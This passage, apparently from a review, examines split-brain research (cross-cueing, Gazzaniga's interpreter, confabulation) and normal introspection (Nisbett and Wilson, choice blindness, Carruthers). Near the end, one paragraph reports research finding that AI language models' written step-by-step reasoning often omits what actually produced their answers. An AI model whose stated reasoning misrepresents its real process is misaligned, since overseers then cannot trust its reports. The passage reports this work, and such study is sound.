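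Attention seems to cross between the hemispheres as well. Holtzman and his colleagues reported in 1981 that after surgery both hemispheres could still use information about the whole visual field to direct attention, even though the identity of a stimulus did not cross. They suggested that this might explain why the hemispheres do not constantly compete to control the patient's behavior. If both hemispheres attend to the same thing, both hands will usually work on it, even if no single process makes decisions for both.

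The three explanations cover different results:

| What patients can do | Cross-cueing | Same-side arm control | Pathways below the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point with either hand to where something appeared | Yes, if the cue is fast | Yes, with nothing crossing | Yes |
| Say where something appeared on the left | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name a digit on the left from a small known set | Yes, with a delay | No | Possibly |
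| Judge whether lines on the two sides join up | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Draw both words with the left hand without combining their meanings | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |

### The argument from reaction times

In *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017), Pinto, Lamme and de Haan replied mainly that cues take time. When their patients pointed to the location of a stimulus, they were not significantly slower with the hand on the opposite side from the stimulus than with the hand on the same side. If the opposite hand had depended on cues, the cues would have had to be nearly as fast as processing within a single hemisphere.

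Volz and colleagues answer that the patients had been practising such cues for years. When an obstacle suddenly appears on one side of a driver, the hemisphere that did not receive the visual input has to get the obstacle's location quickly so that both hands can respond. Pinto and colleagues think patients have no reason to develop elaborate cues, because moving the eyes and head in daily life keeps both hemispheres fully informed. That is true for most of the day, but it is less convincing for the moment before the driver's eyes move.

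The pointing times are evidence against a slow cue like L.B.'s, which should cause an easily detected delay of 200 milliseconds or more, but not against same-side arm control, which predicts no delay. Spoken answers would be a better test because arm control can't explain them. But Pinto's team had not reported reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, as Volz and colleagues complain. If a patient named things on the left as quickly as things on the right, that would be strong evidence against cueing. Their letter also proposes recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout an experiment, which might detect cues directly.

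### What DDC could combine

Pinto's model also has a difficulty, since it is odd that one agent with access to both halves of the view cannot say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two experiments in which Pinto and a larger team investigated this with DDC.

In the first test, two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, either both on one side of the middle or one on each side. DDC said whether they were the same and then rated his confidence. He did better than chance only when both shapes were on one side. Yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of the trials with shapes on different sides, compared with 21 per cent of the others, and he remarked that the different-side trials were much easier.

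The researchers suggest that an intact brain joins the two halves of the view automatically, and that DDC still assumed his brain was doing so and had no reason to try anything else. So in the second experiment they forced him to handle the shapes one at a time. A square or a circle appeared on one side, and after a pause either a question mark or an X appeared on the same side or the other. DDC had to answer "X" if he saw an X and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark.

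He was right 80.8 per cent of the time when the two displays were on different sides and 74.2 per cent when they were on the same side. The trials with a question mark are more informative, because an X reveals the answer by itself. He scored 68.7 per cent across sides and 58.7 per cent within a side on the question-mark trials. The team relies mainly on these scores to argue that conscious processing stays unified.

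The scores support this less strongly than the researchers suggest. They call his memory of the first shape almost perfect, but someone who recognised the question mark and had forgotten the shape could guess between a square and a circle and be right half the time. With at most 48 trials of each kind, 68.7 per cent is better than chance, but 58.7 per cent is not clearly better.

The task also suits cross-cueing well. DDC answered aloud, so when the shape was on the left, his speaking hemisphere needed only one bit of information, whether it was a square or a circle, and the pause gave him time to pass that across. The researchers reply that a patient with a partial cut had failed an earlier matching task that also included a delay, and that patients would notice themselves using a deliberate cueing strategy, but theirs have never mentioned one. L.B. did mention one, though only after using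 it successfully. DDC's misplaced confidence fits either account, since a patient who thinks he can already see the match has no reason to cue himself or to think it through.

### A new group of patients

In the University of Amsterdam's statement on the 2017 results, *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto said he hoped to repeat them with more patients, whose numbers were falling fast. A new group has since become available in Bielefeld, Germany. It includes the three patients with complete cuts from Bekir and colleagues' comparison, and BT, the fourth patient, who kept a strand of the corpus callosum. According to Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025), BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming dangerously congested.

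The experimenters held up fingers on one side and asked the patient how many there were. They touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place on that hand or the other. They also had the patient name objects by touch. The table compares scores on uncrossed and crossed trials.

| Patient | Months since surgery | Fingers counted: uncrossed, crossed | Touches located: uncrossed, crossed | Objects named: uncrossed, crossed |
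|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT (partial cut) | 70 | 4 of 4, 4 of 4 | 10 of 10, 10 of 10 | 5 of 5, 4 of 5 |
| TJ | 34 | 3 of 3, 0 of 3 | 26 of 26, 4 of 30 | 6 of 6, 0 of 1 |
| LJ | 26 | Not available | 3 of 4, 0 of 3 | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 |
| NR | 6 | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 7 of 8, 3 of 8 | 5 of 5, 3 of 5 |

Most of these results come from very few trials. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand. The researchers count this as failure because it is not statistically better than guessing, but a slightly longer test might have led to a different conclusion. TJ's touch scores are much more reliable. She found the right place on the same hand every time but on the other hand only 4 times in 30, when guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time.

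Bekir and colleagues found no sign that these patients could respond equally well with either hand, and they suggest that DDC and DDV could do so because of cross-cueing. But their bedside tests differed from Pinto's. Most required the patient to identify something, and both groups expect that kind of information to transfer poorly between the hemispheres. The touch results are harder to reconcile with Pinto's, because the patient had to report only a location, and Pinto's colleagues had earlier reported that other split-brain patients could detect and locate touches however they responded.

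Some of the German patients have since taken a computerised version of Pinto's task while an eye-tracker monitored where they looked. Michael Miller, who leads the California side of the project, reported at a March 2026 symposium that his team found no indication of unified control across the hemispheres. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's summary of the symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), gives no scores. De Haan defended the 2017 findings at the same session, so the two groups now report opposite results from similar tests on different people.

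Time since surgery might explain the difference. Bekir and colleagues tested the German patients with complete cuts less than three years after their operations, while Pinto tested DDC and DDV many years after theirs. If patients learn to cue themselves, or if pathways below the cortex slowly take over some of the work, the German patients may not have had enough time for these changes to develop fully.

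### What a centimetre of fibres can do

BT's intact performance led the team to look at activity in his brain. Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients at rest and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity (*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, 2025). Petrova, in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025), reports that the team compared six patients, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones, with 100 healthy adults. One of the two partial patients still had about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum, while BT had about 10 per cent.

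In the four patients with complete cuts, connectivity between the hemispheres fell dramatically, and networks that normally span both sides were largely confined to one. In both patients with partial cuts, connectivity looked almost the same as in the healthy adults.

The researchers favour the explanation that BT's brain reorganised itself after surgery. Earlier cases give this some support, because patients who kept only the same region of the corpus callosum showed partial disconnection when tested within about six months of surgery. But BT may simply have kept more fibres than they did. Nobody tested him soon after his operation, so the scans cannot show whether he had symptoms that later disappeared.

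BT's case also bears on whether pathways below the cortex are enough to integrate the hemispheres. All the German patients still have these pathways, but only those who kept part of the corpus callosum show full integration. In *Structure-function dependencies in large-scale networks*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) simulated cuts in data from healthy brains and likewise found that the connections below the cortex were not enough to support widespread cooperation between the hemispheres. These connections may still carry cruder information, such as the location of a flash or the slope of a line.

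Other scans show more remaining coordination between the hemispheres. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that the main visual and auditory areas were active on both sides in every patient, whether all or part of the corpus callosum had been cut. De Haan and colleagues mention a patient with all the major commissures cut whose brain activity was still correlated to a normal degree between the hemispheres in at least two pairs of matching regions.

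However, activity in two brain regions can rise and fall together without any exchange between them if both are responding to the same input. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. Connectivity between the hemispheres increased during the film, and not only in the areas that handle sensation and movement. Outside the laboratory, a patient's hemispheres receive much the same sights and sounds nearly all the time, so some of their agreement may need no link between them.

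Miller's team has begun scanning patients repeatedly after surgery to see when any reorganisation happens, which Miller suspects is in the first year. The same patients could also repeat Pinto's task over the years. If a patient with a complete cut fails it now but passes later, recordings of the eyes and face would help show whether the patient had learned to cue.

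## How do patients explain actions their speaking hemisphere did not start?

After the operation, a patient can still see his left hand move and feel himself get out of a chair, so his speaking hemisphere receives plenty of information about what his body does, even when it has none about what started the action. In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux began asking patients to explain such actions, and they knew that some of the explanations were wrong.

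### The chicken and the shovel

The best-known case is P.S., the boy who spelled out answers with Scrabble tiles. The experimenters flashed a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and, at the same time, a chicken's foot to his left. P.S. then pointed with each hand to the picture that went best with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Both choices were correct. With four pictures for each hand to choose from, random pointing would get both right only one time in sixteen.

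The experimenters then asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel. In his Scientific American article, Gazzaniga recalls that the patient answered "quick as a flash" that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

The real reason he pointed to the shovel was the snow, which only his right hemisphere had seen. His left hemisphere had access to the chicken's foot, the instruction to find matching pictures, and the sight of his own hand on the shovel. An explanation connecting these had to involve the chicken.

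As the work on cross-cueing showed, some information gets between the hemispheres by other routes. That is less of a problem here than in most split-brain experiments. If a hint of snow had reached the speaking hemisphere, P.S. would have had a much better reason to offer than chicken sheds, so that information should have made his answer more accurate.

This evidence is valuable mainly because the experimenters caused the actions themselves, so they could check the patients' explanations against the real cause. When somebody explains why they chose a car or left a job, nobody has an independent record of the cause.

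### Four more cases

Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient whose right hemisphere received a written command to stand up. He stood, and when asked why, he said he was thirsty and wanted to get a drink. A 2024 psychology textbook from Macmillan Learning contains a similar story, in which the command is "Walk" and the patient says he is going to get a Coke. In either version the man may really have been thirsty, but he was wrong to think that thirst was why he got up.

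In another test, the right hemisphere received the word "smile" and the left received "face", and the patient drew a smiling face. When the experimenter asked why, he answered, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?" His left hemisphere had received "face", which explained part of the drawing, and his answer supplied a motive for the smile.

J.W., the patient who played the number-guessing game with his left hand, once drew a cowboy hat with that hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. De Haan and colleagues report that his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. They do not report that he made up a reason.

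In the last case, L.B. gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to pictures that only his right hemisphere received. After three thumbs-down in a row, the experimenter asked about the third, and L.B. said, "Guess I'm antisocial." Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that he could have said he wasn't the one who gave the thumbs-down. Instead he took the ratings as his own and drew a conclusion about his character from them.

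### The interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux proposed that the left hemisphere contains a process that explains behaviour and events, which they called the interpreter. The left hemisphere detects an action that has already happened or is under way by sight and feeling, much as it would any other event. The interpreter combines this with other information available to the left hemisphere, including recent experience, the instructions, and general knowledge of what shovels are for. It produces a cause that fits, and the patient gives this as his reason for acting.

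Nothing in this sequence marks the result as a guess, which would explain why a patient can be wrong without feeling that they are making something up. The sequence would also explain why the speaker is so often right. The same process may have produced P.S.'s statement that he had picked the chicken because of the chicken's foot, but this time the information it drew on included the true cause.

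Gazzaniga also claims that this process is more or less unstoppable. In a passage that Marinsek and Gazzaniga quote, he writes that the interpreter is "driven to generate explanations and hypotheses regardless of circumstances". He thinks of the brain as a collection of modules, separate units that each do a specific job, and argues that people feel like a single self because the interpreter fits the output of many modules into one account. He also suggests that evolution might have favoured the interpreter because an animal that works out why something happened can cope better the next time it happens.

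If Gazzaniga is right, a person's sense of being the single source of their actions is one of the brain's explanations, and they could have it even if there were no single source. A few odd answers from a few patients cannot establish this, so Gazzaniga and his colleagues also looked for the interpreter in experiments where nobody asks patients to explain their actions.

### Guessing, false memories and causes

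In George Wolford's guessing task, the two hemispheres used different strategies to guess where a light would appear. Gazzaniga proposes that only the left hemisphere looks for a pattern in the random sequence.

Looking for a pattern in a random sequence loses fairly few correct guesses. If the light appears at the top with probability p, a person who guesses "top" at that same rate, instead of every time, lowers their expected accuracy by (2p − 1)(1 − p). For p = 0.8, accuracy falls from 80 to 68 per cent, and for any light that favours the top the loss is never more than 12.5 percentage points. In a world with real patterns, the habit could gain many times what it loses in a random one, which fits Gazzaniga's evolutionary argument.

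The scores alone do not show that anyone was looking for a pattern, because someone who copied the proportions with no theory about the light would also get 68 per cent. Gazzaniga's other evidence is that patients, when asked to explain what they were doing, always came up with a theory, "no matter how outlandish". But these explanations are spoken answers to a why-question, the kind of evidence the guessing task was supposed to back up.

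The memory experiments are cleaner. Elizabeth Phelps, Janet Metcalfe and Margaret Funnell all studied how the separated hemispheres handle new information. In the best-known design, patients see a series of pictures that tell an everyday story, such as a man getting up and going to work. Later they see a mix of old and new pictures, one hemisphere at a time, and indicate which they have seen before. Some of the new pictures would fit the story and others are unrelated to it.

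Patients wrongly "recognised" many of the new pictures that fitted the story when tested through the left hemisphere, but far fewer when tested through the right. The hemispheres did about equally well with the unrelated pictures, so the left was not simply more inclined to say yes. Gazzaniga takes this to mean that the left hemisphere stores the gist of a story and later accepts whatever agrees with it. P.S.'s answer about the shovel was similar, in that it gave a detail that fitted the story he already had.

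Gazzaniga also cites Michael Miller's brain scans of healthy people, which showed activity in left prefrontal regions when they recalled false memories. Gazzaniga's article presents one scan under the claim that false memories originate in the left hemisphere. In that scan, a region was active on both sides during false memories but only on the right during true ones. This links the left hemisphere to false memories but does not show that they originate there.

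The interpreter cannot be the source of every judgement about what caused what. When a ball rolls up to a second ball, which moves off at once, people see the first push the second. The impression weakens if there is a pause before the second ball moves or a gap between the two. Working out a cause nobody can see, such as which of several switches controls a light, is a different ability. *Dissociating causal perception and causal inference in the brain* (2005), which UCSB's *Publications* lists among Gazzaniga's articles, separated the two abilities in split-brain patients. The right hemisphere did better at seeing collisions as causal, while inferring an unseen cause depended on the left.

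The right hemisphere also goes beyond the visual information it receives. Four discs with a wedge missing from each can make people see a rectangle that isn't there, lying on top of the discs. Patients could judge with either hemisphere whether such a rectangle was fat or thin. When the experimenters drew a line across the opening in each disc, so that the rectangle seemed to lie behind the discs, patients could make the judgement only with the right hemisphere. Paul Corballis, who ran these experiments with Gazzaniga and others, later proposed that the right hemisphere has its own interpreter, which works out what is in a scene from incomplete visual information.

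This proposal changes the meaning of "interpreter". If both hemispheres fill gaps in the information they handle, then filling gaps is common in brains, and the left hemisphere is special mainly because it uses language, so it states its guesses as explanations.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), a review of research on split-brain patients, people with delusions, people with brain damage and healthy volunteers, argues that the left hemisphere produces hypotheses to fill gaps and the right rejects those that conflict with reality. On this account, a split-brain patient gives a false reason because his left hemisphere produces an explanation, as it always does, and surgery has cut it off from the right hemisphere, which would normally reject the explanation. In the shovel case, the right hemisphere also held the fact that refuted it.

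But the speaking hemisphere can do some checking on its own. A patient who says he drew a question mark corrects himself as soon as he opens his eyes and sees a dollar sign, because he now has evidence he lacked before.

### How many patients, and how often?

The famous cases don't show how common this kind of confabulation is. Gazzaniga's 1998 article gives one exchange with one patient, and Marinsek and Gazzaniga give three exchanges with no more than three patients. Neither reports how many times experimenters asked patients to explain themselves, what share of the answers were false, or a rule for deciding what counted as a confabulation.

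If a patient invents a reason on only 5 per cent of the occasions when someone asks him why he did something, an experimenter who asks once still has a one in twenty chance of getting a false reason. A single false answer is therefore compatible with almost any rate from 5 to 100 per cent. It is even weaker evidence of the rate because people repeat striking answers and forget dull ones.

The five answers are also different sorts of answer:

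| Case | Did the patient give a reason? | Was the reason false? |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | Yes | Yes, if he meant it as the cause of his choice |
| Standing up | Yes | Yes |
| Smiling face | Sort of, as a joke or a retort | Unclear |
| Cowboy hat | None reported | Does not apply |
| Three thumbs-down | Yes, with "guess" in front of it | Probably |

Only the man who stood up gave an answer that is hard to interpret any other way. In the shovel case, the interpretation depends largely on how P.S. understood the question. He had just done a matching task, where "Why did you choose that one?" usually means "How does it go with the picture?" A shovel does go with a chicken, since it can be used to clean out the chicken shed. If P.S. understood the question that way, he gave a fair answer about fit, which the experimenters treated as a false answer about causes. They could have avoided this by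 asking him what he had seen that made his left hand choose the shovel.

The results are hard to generalise because only the few patients whose right hemispheres can read, such as P.S., could take a test like the command to stand up. J.W.'s explanations are also hard to interpret. Once his right hemisphere had some speech, experimenters could not assume that what he said came from the left hemisphere.

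Sources directly disagree about what patients say when they have no access to the cause of an action. The Macmillan textbook teaches that they do not answer "I don't know". *Creative brains* (2014), a paper on how designers think, goes further and describes the interpreter as a system that "cannot tolerate indeterminacy or uncertainty". Schechter, writing about the patient who points to a key, lists "I don't know" as an ordinary answer alongside confabulating and working out the right one, and she cites a 1971 study by Levy, Nebes and Sperry for the last. Sperry's own patients were sometimes unable to explain a drawing, or remarked on their own puzzling behaviour. Schechter's description fits the record better, because the textbook generalizes to all patients what some patients have done.

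A study measuring how often patients confabulate would not be hard to design, though it would need split-brain patients. The experimenters would ask for an explanation on every trial, and raters who didn't know what the screen had shown would sort all the answers into admissions of ignorance, guesses offered as guesses, confident claims and jokes. Comparing these answers with the real causes would give a rate of confabulation for each patient. The experimenters would also include trials where the speaking hemisphere did have the cause, and tell patients that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. If the false reasons mostly disappeared after that instruction, some of what Gazzaniga calls a drive to explain would be a wish to be helpful.

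### A special module, or ordinary inference?

P.S.'s answer is less puzzling than it first seems, because it was a reasonable inference from the information he had. He had information about only one picture, the chicken's foot, he had been told to find things that matched, and his hand was on a shovel. A stranger with the same information might well have come up with the chicken shed too. His mistake was to assume that the chicken's foot was the only picture.

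That assumption is odd, because P.S. had sat through many trials with pictures on both sides and so had good grounds for suspecting that something had appeared on the left. The patient in Schechter's example reasons in this way, from a finger on a key to the word KEY, but his problem is easier. A key is easy to match to the word "key", whereas a shovel could go with snow, a garden, a building site or a grave. P.S. could have inferred little more than that he must have seen something to do with digging, while a story about chickens was complete and readily available.

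Patients also admit ignorance quite easily when asked what was on the left. They say that they saw nothing or that they don't know, and P.S. could not name the missing words in the Scrabble test. If the left hemisphere could not tolerate not knowing, it should give a false word as readily as a false reason. One possible explanation is that patients have different evidence when asked what they saw than when asked why they acted. A person who tries to remember what he saw and finds nothing has a good reason to say "nothing". But he can always find a reason that would have made sense of his action, and being asked why he did it implies that there was one.

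Still, ordinary inference under pressure doesn't explain all the results. In the memory experiments, the patients had no need to justify themselves, yet the left hemisphere made more of one kind of mistake. The hemispheres also differed in the guessing task, whatever the cause. These results support the idea that the left hemisphere tends to go beyond its evidence in a way that keeps a story consistent.

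A tendency of this kind is not enough to show that a separate module explains one's own actions. Researchers would need to find that ability separated from the rest of reasoning, for example in someone who explains other people's behaviour normally but not their own. The split-brain cases cannot show this, because the same left hemisphere handles speech, memory and general reasoning. A simpler test would be to show the patient a film of somebody else in the experiment, with only the chicken's foot visible, and ask why that person chose a shovel. If the patient gave the same answer just as fast, then the interpreter would have no privileged role in explaining the patient's own behaviour.

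Gazzaniga might accept this, since he applies the interpreter to flashing lights as well as to hand movements. But the hypothesis then becomes the more modest one that the left hemisphere reasons about causes, and that when the cause of a person's own action is missing, it reasons about that action as it would about anything else. The evidence is fairly good for this version but poor for a dedicated device that must always produce an answer.

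### A false reason and a false claim to have acted

In Marinsek and Gazzaniga's reading, the man who stood up claimed both that the action was his and that he did it with a particular intention. They count both claims as part of an "illusion of control", in which the left hemisphere mistakenly claims an action that the right hemisphere began and carried out.

When he says "I did it because I was thirsty," he is wrong about the thirst, but his claim that he did it is much harder to fault. His body stood up, and he had agreed to take part in an experiment and follow the instructions. The command took effect through his own ability to read and control his legs. If the experimenter had lifted him out of the chair, or if a doctor had tapped his knee and his leg had kicked, both claims would have been false.

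"I stood up" would be false only if "I" referred just to the part of him that was speaking. In Marinsek and Gazzaniga's shorthand, that part is the whole patient minus his right hemisphere, and a man who says "I" doesn't obviously mean to leave out part of his own brain. Someone who believes that the surgery created two subjects could insist on this narrower meaning, but would need a separate argument, because the patient's false reason for standing up doesn't establish it.

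L.B.'s remark shows how much the two kinds of claim can differ. His thumb signals matched his spoken opinions of the same pictures, so he really held the verdicts he took responsibility for. If he was wrong about anything, it was in concluding that three such opinions made him antisocial.

By saying that he got up for a drink, the man who stood up also implied that he had decided to get one, and this error matters more to the idea of a decision point. No such decision led him to stand up, yet he apparently reported it as easily as he would have reported a real one. A sincere report of a decision is therefore not enough to show that the decision took place, let alone where. His claim to have stood up did not depend on that report, so it still holds.

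Marinsek and Gazzaniga add that patients never give any sign of having two duelling minds, even when their hands are in conflict. That evidence comes mostly from speech, and so from one hemisphere. With P.S., the experimenters could have flashed the question to his right hemisphere and let him spell out with his left hand why he had chosen the shovel. If he had spelled SNOW while saying "chicken shed", each hemisphere would have explained the same act from the information it had, but only the right hemisphere's explanation would have been correct.

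## Do people with intact brains explain their actions in the same way?

Gazzaniga believes that the surgery exposed a process that produces everyone's explanations of their own actions. Split-brain experiments cannot establish this. They show what a speaking hemisphere does when it has no access to the cause of an action, but in these patients the surgeon had cut the main route by which the cause could have reached it. People with intact brains still have that route, so they may explain their actions differently.

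If people with intact brains infer their reasons, they should sometimes give false reasons as confidently as true ones, and they should explain their choices no better than an outsider who knows the same outward facts. If they know their reasons more directly, they should do better than the outsider and notice when somebody credits them with a choice they did not make.

The claim also has a modest version, that everybody falls back on inference when they don't know the real cause of their actions, and a strong version, that people always infer their reasons, even when they get them right.

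### Stockings and detergents

Around the time Gazzaniga and LeDoux were questioning P.S., Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued for something close to the strong version in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They proposed that people explain a choice by judging how plausible it is that a given factor would have led to it, using theories they have mostly picked up from their culture, rather than by consulting a memory of the mental process behind it. Their explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit.

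In the best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

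In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then did a word-association task. Those who had learned this pair were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known detergent or liking the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who reported an influence on a given answer ranged from zero to 2.4 times the number the pairs had probably influenced.

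These experiments show that a group was influenced, but not which of its members were. Suppose 4 of 40 students say "Tide" without the word pair and 8 of 40 say it with the pair. The pair probably accounts for four of the eight answers, but nobody can tell which four. A student who would have said "Tide" anyway may be right that it came to mind because it is famous. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some of their subjects may have correctly named another factor as more important.

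They also admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the review was selective and that subjects' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the results.

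More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that a person could introspect only on the process. A shopper may know that she compared the weave and the sheerness without knowing that the stockings' position influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of her report about what she attended to, but it does not support the claim that she chose the stockings because they were sheerer, since they were no sheerer than the others.

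Her situation also differs from that of P.S. His speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, while she could see all four pairs and where they lay. She just didn't know that their position had affected her.

### Comparing people with outsiders

The shovel case raised the question of whether P.S. would explain a stranger's choice the way he explained his own. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had already tested something similar in people with intact brains. Women read a long file about a job applicant, and the experimenters varied five details in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not read the file, estimated how such details would influence their own judgements.

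The table shows correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, a trait for which people share clear ideas about what should count. The outsiders were also accurate, and their estimates correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

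That is a good standard, but this study was a weak test of it. With five details, each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, so by the usual formula a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The averages also hide differences between readers. If the spilled coffee put one reader off and amused another, both could report this correctly while the average effect was close to zero. Critics who reanalysed the data with other statistical tests found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

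### Faces that people did not choose

To show that a particular person's explanation is false, an experimenter needs an independent record of what that person did. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get one. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, except on three of the 15 trials, when he secretly handed over the other one. He sometimes asked people why they had made their choice.

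People remarked on only 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) when they happened. Including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26 per cent. People who could take as long as they liked to choose noticed more switches than those who had two or five seconds. People were not reliably more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked quite different. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

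Some of the reasons people gave cannot have been their original ones. A person who had chosen a blonde woman might be handed a photograph of a dark-haired one and say they chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Three raters who did not know which reports followed a switch found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons for switched and unswitched faces.

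Johansson and colleagues note that, on a radical reading, the similarity between the true and false reasons casts doubt on the ordinary ones too. But many of the reasons were so general that the researchers could not link them to either face. Raters would struggle to tell whether such remarks were true, whatever process produced them. People can also answer "why did you choose her?" with "this is what I like about her", which can be true of a face they did not choose. The shovel case has the same ambiguity.

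*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, connected the 2005 result with Gazzaniga's interpreter. Researchers have also found the effect outside the laboratory. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, describes shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and explained their preference while sampling it again. The experimenters had secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with moral decisions and with people's reports of their own symptoms.

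### Noticing without saying so

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out that people were just afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), using a computerised version with 64 people. They switched 8 choices in 30 and measured pupil size, which increases with surprise. Afterwards they told the participants about the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet.

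With colour photographs, 41 participants reported 56 per cent of the switches as they happened and later identified 84 per cent. The first switch gives the best comparison because nobody yet had a reason to be suspicious. Only 10 people mentioned it at the time, but 31 identified it afterwards. Of the ten participants who never reported a switch, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for the picture in front of them.

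These people look exactly like confabulators in the record of the experiment, but they knew they had not chosen the picture. They were playing along, whereas confabulators sincerely give a false account.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the switches they did not report, but that figure combines very different results from two experiments. People later identified 115 of 138 unreported switches with colour photographs, but only 20 of 68 with black-and-white faces. The faces are much closer to the 2005 experiment, and most of the unreported switches with them may have gone unnoticed, or people may have noticed them and forgotten. Identifying a pair afterwards is also imperfect evidence of having noticed the switch at the time, because someone who knows about the trick can look at the pair again and work out which picture they would have chosen.

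Pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported them. With the faces, this happened even for switches that people neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of noticing, though pupils might also respond to things a person never becomes aware of. They concede that their results may not fully apply to the card trick, where doubting the picture means doubting a physical object one has just been handed.

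Familiarity also affects how often people notice a switch. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85 per cent of the switches, and another in which people detected almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams. The evidence on personal relevance is mixed, as the title of a 2014 study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, indicates.

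People also keep track of how they made a choice. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it by making the wrong movement. So people sometimes trust the movement they made over the outcome they wanted.

### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers developed the strong version into a full theory in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. He holds that people understand their own minds with the same ability they use to understand other people's. This ability has direct access to perceptions, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. It has to infer judgements, intentions and decisions, which philosophers call attitudes, from these. A woman at a party who hears herself think "I should go" interprets this as a decision to leave, much as a friend would if she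 said it aloud. She still knows her own mind better than her friend does, because she has far more evidence. She doesn't notice herself interpreting, because she does it quickly and unconsciously.

Carruthers uses the split-brain cases to question the feeling that we have direct access to our own intentions. The man who gets up on the command "Walk" and says he is going for a Coke apparently credits himself with that intention as naturally as anyone else would. But his speaking hemisphere could not have detected it directly, because the command had gone to the other hemisphere. If interpretation can feel like direct access to him, the feeling does not show that anyone else has direct access.

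This is a good argument against relying on the feeling, though nobody measured what the man felt, and Carruthers infers it from his fluent answer. The argument is also compatible with people using two methods, detecting their intentions when they can and interpreting themselves when they can't. Surgery would then have forced the man to interpret himself. Carruthers replies that people with two methods should be able to tell which one they are using, and the patients seem unable to. But some patients say they don't know why they acted, or wonder aloud about it, so they can sometimes tell that something is missing.

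*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) compares the interpreter with the step-by-step reasoning that AI language models write out. That reasoning often omits what produced the answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Šekrst's comparison is an analogy and provides no evidence about how people explain themselves.

### Homes and movies

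In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) put Nisbett and Wilson's standard to a much stronger test. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

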